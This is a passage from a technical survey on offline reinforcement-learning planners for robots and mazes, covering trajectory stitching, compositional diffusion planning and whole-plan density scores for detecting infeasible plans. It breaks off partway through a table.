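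DiffStitch judges how close states are by comparing their coordinates, so it can aim for the far side of a wall. Later methods learn a temporal distance, an estimate of the smallest number of steps between two states. Lee and Choi's method, SCoTS, repeatedly adds a segment that starts a short temporal distance from the end of the current trajectory, preferring segments that lead to less explored areas. A diffusion model smooths each join, but SCoTS has no final test to reject bad joins. Its stitched data produced the last row of the table above. Averaged over all eight maze datasets, the planner's success rate rose from 25.4% to 96.8%. *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses temporal distance without creating new trajectories. Its method groups nearby states, links groups that are close enough in time, and searches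 the resulting graph for the shortest path. On the task that depended most on stitching, it scored 88.3, compared with 1.0 for the best earlier method.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRO*, measured how much the choice of target matters. On four OGBench tasks, a learner averaged 18.6 with the original data, 24.6 with added joins to random targets, 25.9 when the targets were chosen by ordinary distance, and 36.8 when they were chosen by temporal distance. While generating the connecting actions, their method, also called ASTRO, repeatedly predicts where the actions would lead and corrects them according to how far the result is from the target. In one large maze, 5.3% of its joins broke the rules of the simulator, for instance by passing through a wall, compared with 17.4% when a program generated the states first and worked out the actions afterwards. Training on the joins still helped,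 but a planner that relied on any one of them would run a considerable risk.

*NEEDLEWORK* (Ren, Hou and Song, 2026) applies the most demanding test of a join, using camera images of real two-armed robots folding sweaters and putting dishes in a rack. Every short stretch of a recording shows that certain actions lead from one image to another, even if the attempt later fails. The researchers train a verifier on these stretches to predict whether a proposed sequence of actions will reach its target and after how many steps. They set its thresholds to keep false acceptances rare, because an invalid join would teach the robot a wrong action.

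They also recognise that the recorded actions might fail if the robot's hand arrives in the right place but the cloth lies slightly differently. They therefore train the robot on the join and the recorded continuation separately, each with its own images, and the robot chooses what to do next by looking at the real cloth. In 50 trials per task, this raised the success rate over the best alternative by 24 percentage points for sweaters and 18 for dishes. Removing the safeguards generally made the results worse.

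Temporal distance creates a further problem when outcomes are partly random. Suppose a ferry on the way to D is waiting on one day in ten, and otherwise the lorry loses a day. The log contains some fast crossings, so a method that looks for the smallest number of steps may plan as if the lorry could choose a fast crossing. It would rate a route with three such ferries highly, although all three would be waiting on only one trip in 1,000. This can happen even when every transition in the plan has occurred and the state is Markov. The proper Bellman backup avoids the mistake by averaging over the possible next states. Park and colleagues warn that many goal-reaching methods assume deterministic transitions and are too optimistic when this is false. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training on longer windows of joined segments captures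 more useful connections but also accumulates randomness and biases the value estimates.

### The argument from stitching

These results support an argument that a planner does not need whole-trajectory support:

1. In some tasks, no recorded trajectory leads from the start to the goal.
2. Programs that learn only from those recordings reach the goal anyway.
3. They do this by combining steps that the data support.
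4. The tasks in which this works are similar to those in which we want to use the planner.

The first two premises are well established, and they are enough to show that a plan can succeed without whole-trajectory support. In the largest OGBench maze, every recording is less than a seventh as long as the longest route, yet the best method succeeded 87% of the time. A check that required whole-trajectory support would have rejected all those successful routes.

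The evidence is weaker for the third premise, which we need to conclude that per-step support is sufficient. A success rate doesn't measure how close each step was to the data. Some of the successful methods generate unrecorded actions, and the networks in the five-state example succeeded by ignoring the goal. The closed box tasks come closest to establishing the premise, because every state the agent could visit was familiar.

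Success in the mazes shows that a planner can do without support for the complete sequence, but it may still need support for windows of several steps. A route of 30 blocks can't appear in recordings of four blocks, but each stretch of two or three blocks along it may well appear. If the recordings overlap enough, even a check on fairly long windows would accept the route.

### Success where failure costs nothing

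The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Park and colleagues chose simulated worlds and artificial data because researchers can control them. In the versions that supply the simulator's state, a maze robot receives its position, joint angles and velocities, which determine what its next action will do. The same robot also makes all the recordings in a dataset. Nothing corresponds to the lorry's height, so a segment that worked in one recording will work after any other segment that ends in the same state. Under these conditions, support at every step carries over to the whole plan.

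Real systems often don't meet these conditions. Park and colleagues note that virtually every real environment looks random because the agent sees only part of it. This makes the sweater and dish experiments valuable, since a camera can't see everything about a piece of cloth. But their joins are short, and the robot can correct itself as it keeps watching the cloth. They are weaker evidence about a long plan that someone must approve before it starts.

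Benchmarks also count every failure the same. When a simulated robot gets stuck, its average score drops slightly and it starts again. A method that succeeds 87% of the time is a great advance over one that never does, but it would be unacceptable if the other 13% of runs ended in accidents. Even a perfect score is limited evidence, because the number of trials is small. Lee and Choi ran 250 per task, and if 250 independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.2% at the usual 95% confidence level.

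A better test of the fourth premise would include a hidden factor that affects later steps and is linked to where a recording began. Hong, Dragan and Levine used a grid that comes close to this, in which the first steps secretly determined where the goal would be.

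## Generating long plans from short segments

The best results in the previous section's largest maze came from a diffusion planner, which generates all the steps of a plan together instead of one after another. Such a planner can combine familiar segments in an order that does not appear in the recorded data. Whether it does so depends on how much of the plan the network uses to compute each step. The combined plan can still run through a wall, even if every segment is valid.

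### Denoising a whole trajectory

Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, introduced this kind of planner with a system called Diffuser. It treats a trajectory as a table of numbers, with one column for the state and action at each time step. Training takes a recorded trajectory $\tau^0$ and mixes it with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$\tau^i=\sqrt{\alpha_i}\,\tau^0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_i}\;\epsilon .$$

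The noise level $i$ runs from 1 to $N$, and $\alpha_i$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so $\tau^N$ is nearly pure noise. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy trajectory and the noise level and learns to predict the noise by minimising the average of $\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i,i)\|^2$. Removing the predicted noise gives an estimate of the clean trajectory:

$$\hat\tau^0=\frac{\tau^i-\sqrt{1-\alpha_i}\;\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i,i)}{\sqrt{\alpha_i}} .$$

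To make a plan, the program works backwards from noise:

1. Fill the table with random numbers.
2. Estimate the clean trajectory with the network.
3. Move part of the way toward that estimate and add a little fresh noise.
4. Overwrite the first and last states with the real start and goal.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at the next lower noise level until no noise is left.

If the task is to collect rewards, a second network estimates the plan's total reward, and each round also shifts the plan in the direction that raises this estimate.

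Diffuser doesn't use its prediction for one step to predict the next, so it avoids the errors that build up in rollouts. But its procedure doesn't enforce the laws of motion, so a finished plan can contain a physically impossible transition.

### Why a narrow view allows new combinations

Suppose there are $M$ recorded trajectories $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_M$. By Bayes' rule, the best possible estimate of the clean trajectory is a weighted average of the recordings, in which recording $m$ has a weight proportional to

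$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\tau^i-\sqrt{\alpha_i}\,\tau_m\|^2}{2(1-\alpha_i)}\right).$$

As the noise falls, nearly all the weight moves to the closest recording. A network that minimised its training error perfectly would therefore only reproduce recordings.

Now suppose the estimate for each step can depend only on the $r$ steps on either side of it, a range called the network's receptive field. The weights for step $t$ then depend only on how closely that short stretch of the noisy plan matches the same stretch of each recording. The start of the plan can come from one recording and the end from another, provided the two recordings are similar where the plan switches between them.

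A network is shift equivariant if moving a stretch of the noisy plan earlier or later shifts the estimate by the same amount and changes nothing else. With such a network, the average includes stretches from every position in the recordings, so a movement recorded only at the beginning can appear at the end of a plan. A network with both properties tends to generate plans with window support over about $2r+1$ steps, and whole-trajectory support does not affect what it generates.

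Distant parts of the plan still affect each other because denoising takes many rounds. With $r=1$, information travels one step per round, so after 100 rounds the goal can influence a state 100 steps earlier. Janner and colleagues write that "local consistency can drive global coherence". They trained Diffuser only on straight trajectories, and it produced V-shaped plans by joining parts of two lines.

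### Networks that copy their recordings

Stitching does not happen automatically, even though it appears to in that example. In *What Do You Need for Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Planning?*, Clark and Shkurti (2025) tested the two most common types of network in six environments and found that both tended to reproduce their training trajectories.

A set of building blocks describes each trajectory. In a maze, these are the intersections it passes through. A generated plan counts as memorised if a single recording contains all of its building blocks, and as novel otherwise. It is complete if it has at least as many building blocks as the recordings do. A novel plan therefore lacks whole-trajectory support even in this coarse description. The definition can miss new sequences. In one task, a robot that moves the same blocks in a different order still counts as repeating a recording.

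Their maze had about 705,000 possible routes, of which the planners trained on 316. The table gives results for 1,000 generated plans per network. U-Net is the type of network that Diffuser uses, DiT is a transformer, and Eq-Net is Clark and Shkurti's own design.

| Network | Novel plans | Plans that completed the maze |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 0% | 100% |
| DiT | 2% | 99% |
| Eq-Net | 80% | 99% |

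The U-Net repeatedly shortens the sequence, which extends its receptive field over the whole plan and breaks shift equivariance. A transformer connects every step to every other step and receives each step's position. Eq-Net uses only short-range filters and never shortens the sequence. Narrowing its filters raised the share of novel plans from 51% to 97%, while completion fell from 99.1% to 96.5%. Increasing the randomness in sampling hardly changed how many plans were novel until the randomness was high enough to ruin them.

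To separate locality from shift equivariance, Clark and Shkurti gave one version of Eq-Net each step's position, which kept it local but removed shift equivariance. They also trained a U-Net on recordings shifted in time by random amounts, which made it roughly shift equivariant but not local. They then tested whether each network could connect pairs of start and goal that did not appear together in any recording of a smaller maze.

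| Network | Local | Shift equivariant | Goals reached | Distinct successful routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | No | No | 0% | 0 |
| U-Net, shifted recordings | No | Roughly | 0.4% | 0.1 |
| Eq-Net with positions | Yes | No | 13.4% | 11 |
| Eq-Net | Yes | Yes | 83.8% | 117 |

Locality mattered more than shift equivariance, but neither helped much without the other. The comparison is somewhat biased against shift equivariance because the U-Net only approximated it. On a real robot arm with only three recordings, Eq-Net completed a new combination of picking and placing in 77% of trials, while the two standard networks never did.

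More data can replace the special design. In the larger maze, Eq-Net began to produce novel plans at about 60 recordings, DiT at about 600 and the U-Net at about 6,000. The receptive fields of the standard networks also shrank as the data grew, especially in the last rounds of denoising. This is probably because nearby states in a recording are much more closely related than distant ones, and a network needs many examples to learn this. Earlier diffusion planners may have seemed to stitch without difficulty because many of them trained on thousands of trajectories, and some of their test mazes didn't require stitching at all.

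O'Mahoney, Yu and Havoutis (2025), in *Improving Trajectory Stitching with Flow Models*, reached a similar conclusion using a method closely related to diffusion. They trained models on recordings of a robot arm moving between opposite ends of a cross, then tested them on planning movements between neighbouring ends. A U-Net with the start and goal written into the plan missed the required end points by 0.16 on average. The error rose to 0.71 when every part of the network received the start and goal directly, and to 1.73 for a transformer that received them the same way. They call the U-Net local, whereas Clark and Shkurti found that its receptive field covers the whole plan. The amount of data may account for the difference, because O'Mahoney and colleagues collected theirs from 10,000 parallel simulations. A large amount of data wasn't enough on its own, since the error was 0.81 without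 random noise in the recorded actions.

A network that doesn't use distant steps also misses anything important that happened in them. If its view at J doesn't reach back to A, it will send a tall lorry under the low bridge. Clark and Shkurti describe an experiment by other researchers in which a robot had to move a piece of fruit to another slot while a person disturbed it. A model that used the full history copied the recordings too closely. A model with a short memory recovered from the disturbance but didn't retain which fruit to move. Combining the two models' predictions solved the task.

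### Joining overlapping segments

Instead of relying on a network to discover locality, a designer can generate a plan in short segments. CompDiffuser, the planner in *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition*, divides a long plan into $K$ overlapping segments and models each one given only its neighbours:

$$p(\tau\mid s_{\text{start}},s_{\text{goal}})\;\propto\;p(\tau_1\mid s_{\text{start}},\tau_2)\;\prod_{k=2}^{K-1}p(\tau_k\mid\tau_{k-1},\tau_{k+1})\;p(\tau_K\mid\tau_{K-1},s_{\text{goal}}).$$

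Here $\tau_k$ is segment $k$. A single network denoises every segment. In training, it learns to denoise a piece of a recording using the equally noisy overlaps with neighbouring pieces. In planning, all the segments start as noise and the network denoises them together, so each can adapt to its neighbours before any of them is final. In the version used for the main results, the program updates the segments in order at each denoising step, using the newest version of the previous segment to update the next. At the end, it blends the overlaps to form a single trajectory.

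For a four-legged robot in the giant OGBench maze, the plan has nine segments of 160 steps with overlaps of 56, which makes 992 steps in all. CompDiffuser's success rates in the OGBench mazes were:

| Robot | Medium maze | Large maze | Giant maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling point | 100% | 100% | 68% |
| Four-legged robot | 96% | 86% | 65% |
| Humanoid | 91% | 72% | 67% |

An earlier planner that averages neighbouring segments without training on their overlaps reached only 29%, 20% and 5% in the giant mazes. Two later studies reran CompDiffuser and measured lower humanoid results, 42% and 44%.

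These figures also depend on replanning during the run. When the four-legged robot had to follow its first plan to the end, it succeeded in 27% of runs in the giant maze instead of 65%. Some of those failures came from the controller that follows the plan, but 27% is the more relevant figure if someone has to approve the plan before the robot starts. The planner generated only positions. When it also had to generate the robot's joint angles and velocities, success with replanning fell from 65% to 28%.

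### Sound segments in an impossible plan

Suppose a long wall separates an upper corridor from a lower one. Both lead to the goal, and half of the recordings use each. A planner generates nine overlapping segments, and each lies in the upper or the lower corridor with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The chance that the segments agree at all eight joins is

$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^8=\tfrac1{256},$$

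even though every segment looks like a normal recording.

If one segment puts the shared steps at height $+1$ and its neighbour puts them at $-1$, their average is 0, which is inside the wall. Researchers call this mode averaging. Letting one segment overwrite the other avoids this but leaves a jump from one corridor to the other.

CompDiffuser's segments influence each other, so it does much better than 1/256. But in *Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning*, Lee, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that only 15% to 60% of CompDiffuser's plans for the four-legged robot in the giant maze avoided the walls, depending on the task.

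Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Marginal-Preserving Coupled Diffusion Composition for Long-Horizon Planning*, measured how much of this damage happens at the joins. They checked the segments for wall crossings before joining them, then checked the joined plan. For CompDiffuser in the two giant mazes, they found:

| Result | Rolling point | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Every segment valid | 73.4% | 36.4% |
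| Every segment valid, joined plan invalid | 22.8% | 10.0% |
| Joined plan valid | 51.2% | 28.0% |

Checking each segment separately would have accepted 73% of the plans for the rolling point, and 31% of those accepted plans went through a wall. For the four-legged robot, the larger problem was that most plans contained a bad segment.

Running the same check on the finished plan would catch these failures, because the recordings contain no positions inside a wall or jumps between corridors. Such a plan has an unsupported step or transition, unlike the route A–J–D.

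### Sharing noise between neighbours

Zhang and colleagues reduce these conflicts by changing only the random numbers at the start. CompDiffuser draws separate noise for each segment, which makes neighbours more likely to settle in different corridors. Their method, MCDC, gives neighbours partly the same noise. Segment $k$ starts from

$$\epsilon_k=w_{\text{all}}\,\epsilon_{\text{all}}+\frac{w_{\text{join}}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_{e}\epsilon_e+w_{\text{own}}\,\epsilon_{\text{own},k},$$

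where all segments share $\epsilon_{\text{all}}$, the two segments at join $e$ share $\epsilon_e$, and only segment $k$ has $\epsilon_{\text{own},k}$. The sum runs over the segment's $d_k$ joins, and the three weights $w$ set how much noise the segments share. The squares of these weights add up to 1, so each segment on its own still starts from the ordinary Gaussian noise that the network expects.

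To see the effect, suppose the sign of a single noise coordinate decides the corridor. If the coordinates of two neighbours have correlation $\chi$, then

$$\Pr(\text{same corridor})=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\chi}{\pi}.$$

With $\chi=0.5$, the probability that two neighbouring segments agree rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If neighbours have this correlation and other pairs have none, the probability that all nine segments agree is about 1/36 instead of 1/256, which is about seven times higher but still low. The settings for the giant maze produce correlations of 0.55 at the six inner joins and 0.72 at the two outer ones, for which the formula gives an average of 2.4 conflicts per plan instead of 4.

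The real planner does better than this simple model because its segments also adapt to each other during denoising. Sharing noise raised the success rate from 68% to 78% for the rolling point in the giant maze, from 65% to 77% for the four-legged robot and from 42% to 55% for the humanoid, with almost no change in planning time. For the four-legged robot, the share of plans with every segment valid rose from 36% to 86%. This suggests that conflicts between neighbouring segments had been damaging the segments themselves as well as the joins.

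When all segments shared the same noise component and neighbours had no extra noise in common, success in the two giant mazes was slightly lower than with separate noise.

### An update that follows no density

The bad joins may also come from the denoising rule. For a single trajectory, the predicted noise approximates a score, the gradient of the logarithm of a probability density. Following the score moves the plan toward more probable trajectories. Sun, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-based Compositional Diffusion Planning*, prove that averaging or overwriting the overlaps generally produces an update that isn't the gradient of any log density for the whole plan.

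A small example shows why. Let $x$ be a state inside a segment, and $b$ the boundary state that the segment shares with its neighbour. The segment's network predicts that $x$ should equal $b$, while the neighbour's predicts that $b$ should equal some fixed value $m$. Joining the two predictions gives the updates

$$\Delta x=b-x,\qquad \Delta b=m-b .$$

In a gradient, the effect of the boundary $b$ on the update of the segment's interior $x$ must equal the effect of $x$ on the update of $b$. Here the first effect is 1 and the second is 0, so the updates are not a gradient.

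Sun and colleagues therefore start with a single energy for the whole plan. Leaving out the weights that correct for double counting in the overlaps, it is

$$E(\tau)=\sum_k\frac1{2\sigma^2}\,\big\|x_k-\mu_k(b_k)\big\|^2,$$

where $x_k$ holds the current steps of segment $k$, $\mu_k(b_k)$ is the network's prediction for them given the boundary $b_k$, and $\sigma$ is the noise level. Moving downhill in this energy changes the steps inside each segment much as before. It also adds a term to the boundary,

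$$\frac1{\sigma^2}\,J_k^{\top}\big(x_k-\mu_k(b_k)\big),$$

where $J_k$ describes how the prediction changes when the boundary moves. In the small example with $\sigma=1$, this term is $x-b$, so the updates become

$$\Delta x=b-x,\qquad \Delta b=(m-b)+(x-b).$$

Both effects now equal 1. If the steps inside a segment fit the upper corridor, they can move the boundary toward that corridor and so influence the neighbouring segment.

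Computing the exact term requires differentiating the network in every round. Sun and colleagues avoid this by assuming that each state depends mainly on the states just before and after it, which keeps the extra computation proportional to the length of the plan. The shortcut hardly affected the success rate. For the rolling point in the giant maze, it reached 84% in 8 seconds, compared with 86% in 17 seconds for the exact term and 77% in 8 seconds for CompDiffuser.

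The lack of a global log density shows that a planner built from segments doesn't automatically supply a density for the whole plan, which a check on whole-trajectory support would need. Joined plans can still be good without that density. In the small example, the original updates also settle at $x=b=m$. The full method adds the energy term as a correction to CompDiffuser's usual update, so it doesn't follow the energy alone.

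### Searching during denoising

A program can also try many combinations of segments and discard the bad ones. *Compositional Diffusion with Guided Search for Long-Horizon Planning* (Mishra, He and colleagues, 2026) describes CDGS, a method that keeps a batch of unfinished plans. At each noise level, CDGS repeatedly adds and removes noise so that information can travel between distant segments. It then scores every plan by how plausible its segments are and replaces the worst plans with copies of the best.

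In a robot task that required a sequence of four skills, the scoring step raised the success rate from 12% to 84%. In two tasks with seven skills, CDGS succeeded in 48% and 18% of trials, while the same planner without the scoring step never succeeded. A planner that received the correct order of skills in advance reached 64% and 48% on those two tasks. Increasing only the number of candidate plans or only the number of repetitions wasn't enough.

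Mishra and colleagues justify the scoring by saying that a plan is feasible if and only if every local transition in it is feasible. That holds in the mazes but not for the tall lorry. CDGS would keep the lorry's route because each leg looks plausible.

Lee and colleagues developed RCD, a method that needs less compute because it steers a single plan instead of selecting from many. In each round, it moves the plan toward what the network scores as plausible and toward agreement where segments overlap. For the four-legged robot in the giant maze, agreement alone gave 56% success, compared with 79% for plausibility alone and 89% for both. Agreement alone probably did worse because two segments can agree on a position inside the wall.

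Three research groups have compared these planners in that maze. The table gives success rates and, where a group measured it, planning time. The groups used different computers, so the times are comparable only within a column.

| Planner | Lee and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompDiffuser | 67% (9 s) | 72% (17 s) | 65% (12 s) |
| CDGS | 83% (57 s) | 78% (46 s) | 78% (74 s) |
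| Energy correction | – | 82% (25 s) | 81% |
| RCD | 89% (5 s) | – | 75% |
| Shared noise | – | – | 77% (11 s) |

All three groups found that search beats CompDiffuser but takes roughly three to six times as long. Sun and colleagues also ran CDGS with twice as many repetitions, which raised its success rate to 82% and its time to 168 seconds. The ranking of the faster methods is less certain, because RCD scored 89% in its developers' tests but 75% in a competing group's. That 14-point difference is larger than the gaps between most of the methods.

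The methods also work together, since they act on different parts of the process. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, adding shared noise raised CDGS from 78% to 83%, the energy correction from 81% to 83%, and RCD from 75% to 88%. However, shared noise cannot produce a movement that the network never learned.

Rejecting plans that cross a wall on a map of the maze raised CompDiffuser from 65% to 74% and the version with shared noise from 77% to 85%. This filter only works with a correct map.

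## Density models of whole trajectories

A model trained on complete recordings can estimate how probable a whole plan is, which a check on separate steps cannot do. Some planners use such estimates to choose plans, and other programs use related scores to detect bad ones. These scores catch many impossible plans, but each is a single number for the whole plan, so it can be normal even when one step is impossible or when a hundred ordinary deviations are all in the same direction.

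### Adding up log probabilities

An autoregressive model predicts each step of a sequence from all the steps before it. If $x_t$ is the state and action at step $t$, the model's score for a plan is

$$\log p(\tau)=\sum_{t}\log p(x_t\mid x_0,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

In the haulage log, the route A–J–B has probability 1/2, so its score is $\ln\frac12=-0.69$. For A–J–D the last factor is zero, since no lorry from A took the road to D, so the score is $-\infty$. A real network would give it a very low score instead. Rejecting A–J–D because of its score would keep a tall lorry away from the low bridge even though nobody recorded its height, but the route would also be rejected if there were no bridge.

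When states and actions are real numbers, the score is a log density and has no natural zero. Measuring positions in centimetres instead of metres lowers the score by $\ln 100\approx4.6$ per coordinate, or 921 for a plan of 100 two-dimensional positions. A score is therefore informative only when compared with other scores from the same model.

Rhinehart, McAllister and Levine (2018), in *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control*, used such a model to drive a simulated car. They trained it on 25 hours of expert driving to predict the next 40 positions, which cover four seconds. The planner looks for the positions $s$ that maximise

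$$\log q(s\mid\phi)+\log p(G\mid s,\phi),$$

where $q$ is the learned density, $\phi$ is what the car perceives, and the second term rewards plans that reach the goal $G$. In a town that was not in the training data, one version reached its destination without a collision in every run and spent 0.11% of the time in the wrong lane. A planner that used a learned one-step model and a reward for avoiding obstacles succeeded in 48% of runs and spent 20.6% of the time in the wrong lane.

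The density also corrected for bad instructions. When the researchers placed all the waypoints on the wrong side of the road and loosened the goal term, the car still completed all ten runs in the training town and seven of ten in the new one, almost entirely in the correct lane.

But the density is only one term in a sum, so a large enough reward can outweigh it. The researchers added a penalty for simulated potholes, which the experts had never had to avoid. In the training town, the car then hit 10 of 230 potholes instead of 177, partly by driving closer to the centre line and sometimes crossing it. This flexibility is useful, but it means the density doesn't firmly limit how unusual a plan can be. The model also covers only four seconds at a time, so on a ten-minute drive its scores measure window support.

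Janner (2023), in *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control*, describes the Trajectory Transformer, which models a trajectory the way a language model models a sentence. It rounds states, actions and rewards to a fixed set of values and predicts them one after another. To plan, it uses beam search, which extends several partial sequences at once and keeps the most promising. A 100-step trajectory it generated for a simulated humanoid looked the same as a real one, while a leading one-step model drifted into physically implausible poses. Its main drawback is slow planning, which Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Planning in a Compact Latent Action Space*, measured at 1.5 seconds per decision for a simple hopping robot and 32 seconds for a robot hand.

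### A probability threshold for the whole plan

Jiang and colleagues' own planner, TAP, takes less than 0.05 seconds because it searches over compressed actions. One network turns every three steps into one of 512 codes, and another estimates the probability of each code given the starting state and the earlier codes. A 15-step plan is then a sequence of only five codes. TAP scores a plan with $M$ codes $z_1,\dots,z_M$ by

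$$\text{predicted return}+\alpha\ln\min\big(p(z_1,\dots,z_M\mid s_0),\,\beta^M\big).$$

The second term is the same for all plans of that length whose probability is above the threshold $\beta^M$, so only the predicted return distinguishes them. The weight $\alpha$ exceeds the largest possible return, so a plan whose probability is below the threshold by a factor of $e\approx2.7$ incurs a penalty larger than that return.

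Both parts of the score are necessary. With $\beta=10^{-5}$, the planner mostly maximized predicted return, and performance on walking and hopping tasks fell by 30.2%. With $\beta=0.5$, it always picked the most probable plan, which amounts to imitation, and performance fell by 20.2%. Values between 0.002 and 0.1 worked about equally well. Over that range, the probability threshold for a whole plan of five codes varies by a factor of about 300 million, so these results don't identify a specific probability below which the data no longer support a plan.

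Because the threshold falls with each additional code, TAP doesn't reject plans merely for being long. But a plan can pass with one very improbable code if the others are probable enough. With $\beta=0.05$, five codes need a joint probability of at least about $3.1\times10^{-7}$. If four of them each have probability 0.5, the fifth can have a probability as low as one in 200,000.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge another weakness of TAP. It doesn't separate the logging policy's choices from chance events in the environment. If half of the drivers take the road to the ferry, and the ferry is waiting one day in ten, a plan with an immediate crossing has probability 0.05. A detour that only one driver in 20 takes, but whose outcome is certain, has the same probability. The planner can choose the detour, but it can't control whether the ferry is waiting. The test tasks were deterministic, so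 they don't show how much this matters in practice.

### Measuring how much a denoiser changes a plan

A denoising network can also produce a score. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, trained a network $g$ to remove Gaussian noise from recorded trajectories. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the best possible denoiser satisfies

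$$g(x)-x=\sigma^2\,\nabla_x\log p_\sigma(x),$$

where $p_\sigma$ is the density of the noisy data. The change that the denoiser makes thus points towards more probable trajectories. Their planner subtracts a multiple of $\|g(x)-x\|^2$ from the predicted reward. They start from the density of the whole trajectory but apply the penalty to short windows in practice.

On a simulated running robot, the penalty raised the average return of the cross-entropy method from 10,955 to 12,967, a gain smaller than the standard deviation of either result. It made a much bigger difference to a planner that follows the gradient of the predicted reward. That planner drove the simulator into unstable states without the penalty and achieved an average return of 12,796 with it.

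Boney and colleagues point out that a planner can exploit a density model's errors just as it exploits a dynamics model's. They expect their penalty to avoid this because the denoiser represents the gradient directly. However, the gradient is zero at a minimum of the density as well as at a maximum. In the previous section's example, the pulls towards the two corridors at heights $+1$ and $-1$ cancel at height 0, which is inside the wall. Even a perfect denoiser leaves a plan there unchanged, so the penalty is zero. With $\sigma=0.3$, a search that minimises the penalty moves towards height 0 from any height between about $-0.17$ and $0.17$.

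Adding noise before denoising solves this particular problem. Lee, Kim and Choi (2023), in *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis*, define the restoration gap as the average distance between a plan and the version that a diffusion model restores after adding noise:

$$\text{gap}(\tau)=\mathbb E_\epsilon\big[\,\|\tau-\text{restore}(\tau+\sigma\epsilon)\|\,\big].$$

In the corridor example, the gaps depend heavily on the amount of noise. With $\sigma=0.3$, a plan inside the wall ends up in one of the corridors, so its gap is about 1. A plan already in a corridor returns to the same place, so its gap is close to 0. With $\sigma=3$, the noise often carries a good plan from one corridor into the other, and the two gaps become 0.9 and 1.0.

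Lee and colleagues found clearly larger gaps in plans that passed through walls than in ordinary plans in a large maze. They then trained another network to predict the gap and used it to steer the planner towards smaller values, which raised the average score from 123.5 to 135.4. Steering with a discriminator, a network trained to tell generated plans from recorded ones, reached only 127.0, and the researchers observed that the discriminator concentrated on local transitions. When given more computation, the planner steered by the gap predictor found plans with misleadingly small predicted gaps, and its performance dropped. An extra term that discouraged this raised the score to 143.9.

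They also prove that a threshold on the gap can keep both kinds of error rare, but the proof assumes that the log density is much steeper at bad plans than at good ones. The required difference grows with the square root of the number of values in the plan. To keep each error rate below 2%, it must be about $102/\sigma$ for 600 values and $200/\sigma$ for 2,400. A longer plan doesn't make the log density steeper at a single bad transition, so this guarantee is hardest to obtain for the longest plans.

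### Testing a plan while carrying it out

A plan may also become impossible after it starts, for instance because a door turns out to be locked. Zhou, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Online Replanning with Diffusion Models*, therefore recompute a score after every action. Their program replaces the planned next state with the observed one, adds a small amount of noise to the plan, and compares one step of the network's denoising with the step that would lead back to the plan. If both steps have the same random spread, the mismatch at noise level $i$ is

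$$w_i\,\|\tau^0-\hat\tau^0\|^2,\qquad w_i=\frac12\left(\frac{\alpha_{i-1}}{1-\alpha_{i-1}}-\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\right),$$

where $\tau^0$ is the plan, $\hat\tau^0$ is the network's estimate of it, and $\alpha_i$ sets the noise level as in Diffuser. A moderate mismatch makes the program repair the plan by adding some noise and removing it again. A large one makes it start afresh.

With 256 noise levels, the mismatch clearly separated possible from impossible plans at level 15, hardly separated them at level 30, and failed to detect the impossible ones at level 60. In contrast, Lee and colleagues found that the restoration gap tracked performance best at the highest noise they tried. The two scores use the network differently, so a noise level that works well for one may not work for the other.

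Zhou and colleagues also report that their score was insensitive to some failures. Its success depends partly on observations unavailable before the plan starts, so it is weaker evidence about a plan that someone must approve in advance.

SAGE, the method Lu, Han and colleagues (2026) present in *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies*, deliberately scores a plan's first ten actions rather than the whole trajectory. It predicts the result of each action and averages the differences between these predictions and the planned states. It discards the 20% of candidate plans with the largest average error, then chooses among the rest by estimated value minus a small penalty for the error. To test the error measure, the researchers shuffled the actions within a short stretch of a recording. A step inside the shuffled stretch had a larger error than one outside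 it 94% to 99% of the time, depending on the type of task.

| Detector | Bad plans it found in tests | Average benchmark score without and with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Restoration gap, with the extra term | Plans through walls | 120.6 → 128.5 (three mazes) |
| Likelihood test for replanning | Collisions, failed grasps | 119.5 → 159.4 (three mazes) |
| SAGE | Shuffled actions, plans through walls | 95.6 → 97.7 (18 tasks) |

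The rows use different planners and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the detectors. SAGE's gain is small but statistically clear overall. It isn't statistically clear in the three mazes, where the original planner already scored close to the maximum. More importantly, every bad plan in the middle column contains an impossible or failed transition, so none of these results shows whether a detector would flag familiar transitions in a harmful order.

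Even for a single transition, a good score doesn't prove that the robot can make the move. *DDAT* (Bouvier, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a sequence of states from an admissible trajectory, in which some allowed action leads from each state to the next, and notes that steering by the restoration gap doesn't guarantee admissibility. Its method uses a simulator to find which states the robot can reach next, then moves each planned state to the nearest of them. This tests the dynamics directly instead of relying on a statistical judgement, but it requires a correct simulator and can fail when a foot strikes the ground. With such a simulator, the planner would have little need for a learned model of the dynamics.

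### One impossible step among many

Suppose a 100-step plan has a log density of $-1$ at 99 steps and $-40$ at the remaining one. The average is

$$\frac{99\times(-1)+(-40)}{100}=-1.39,$$

only slightly below that of a normal plan, although the bad step is $e^{39}$ times less probable than its neighbours.

A threshold fitted to recordings of the same length can do better than a rough cut-off such as $-2$. If the log densities of ordinary steps vary independently around $-1$ with a standard deviation of 1, the total for 100 steps has a standard deviation of 10. The bad step lowers the total by 39, which is easy to notice, but the same step becomes harder to detect as plans get longer.

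| Steps in the plan | Average log density | Standard deviations below a normal total |
|---|---|---|
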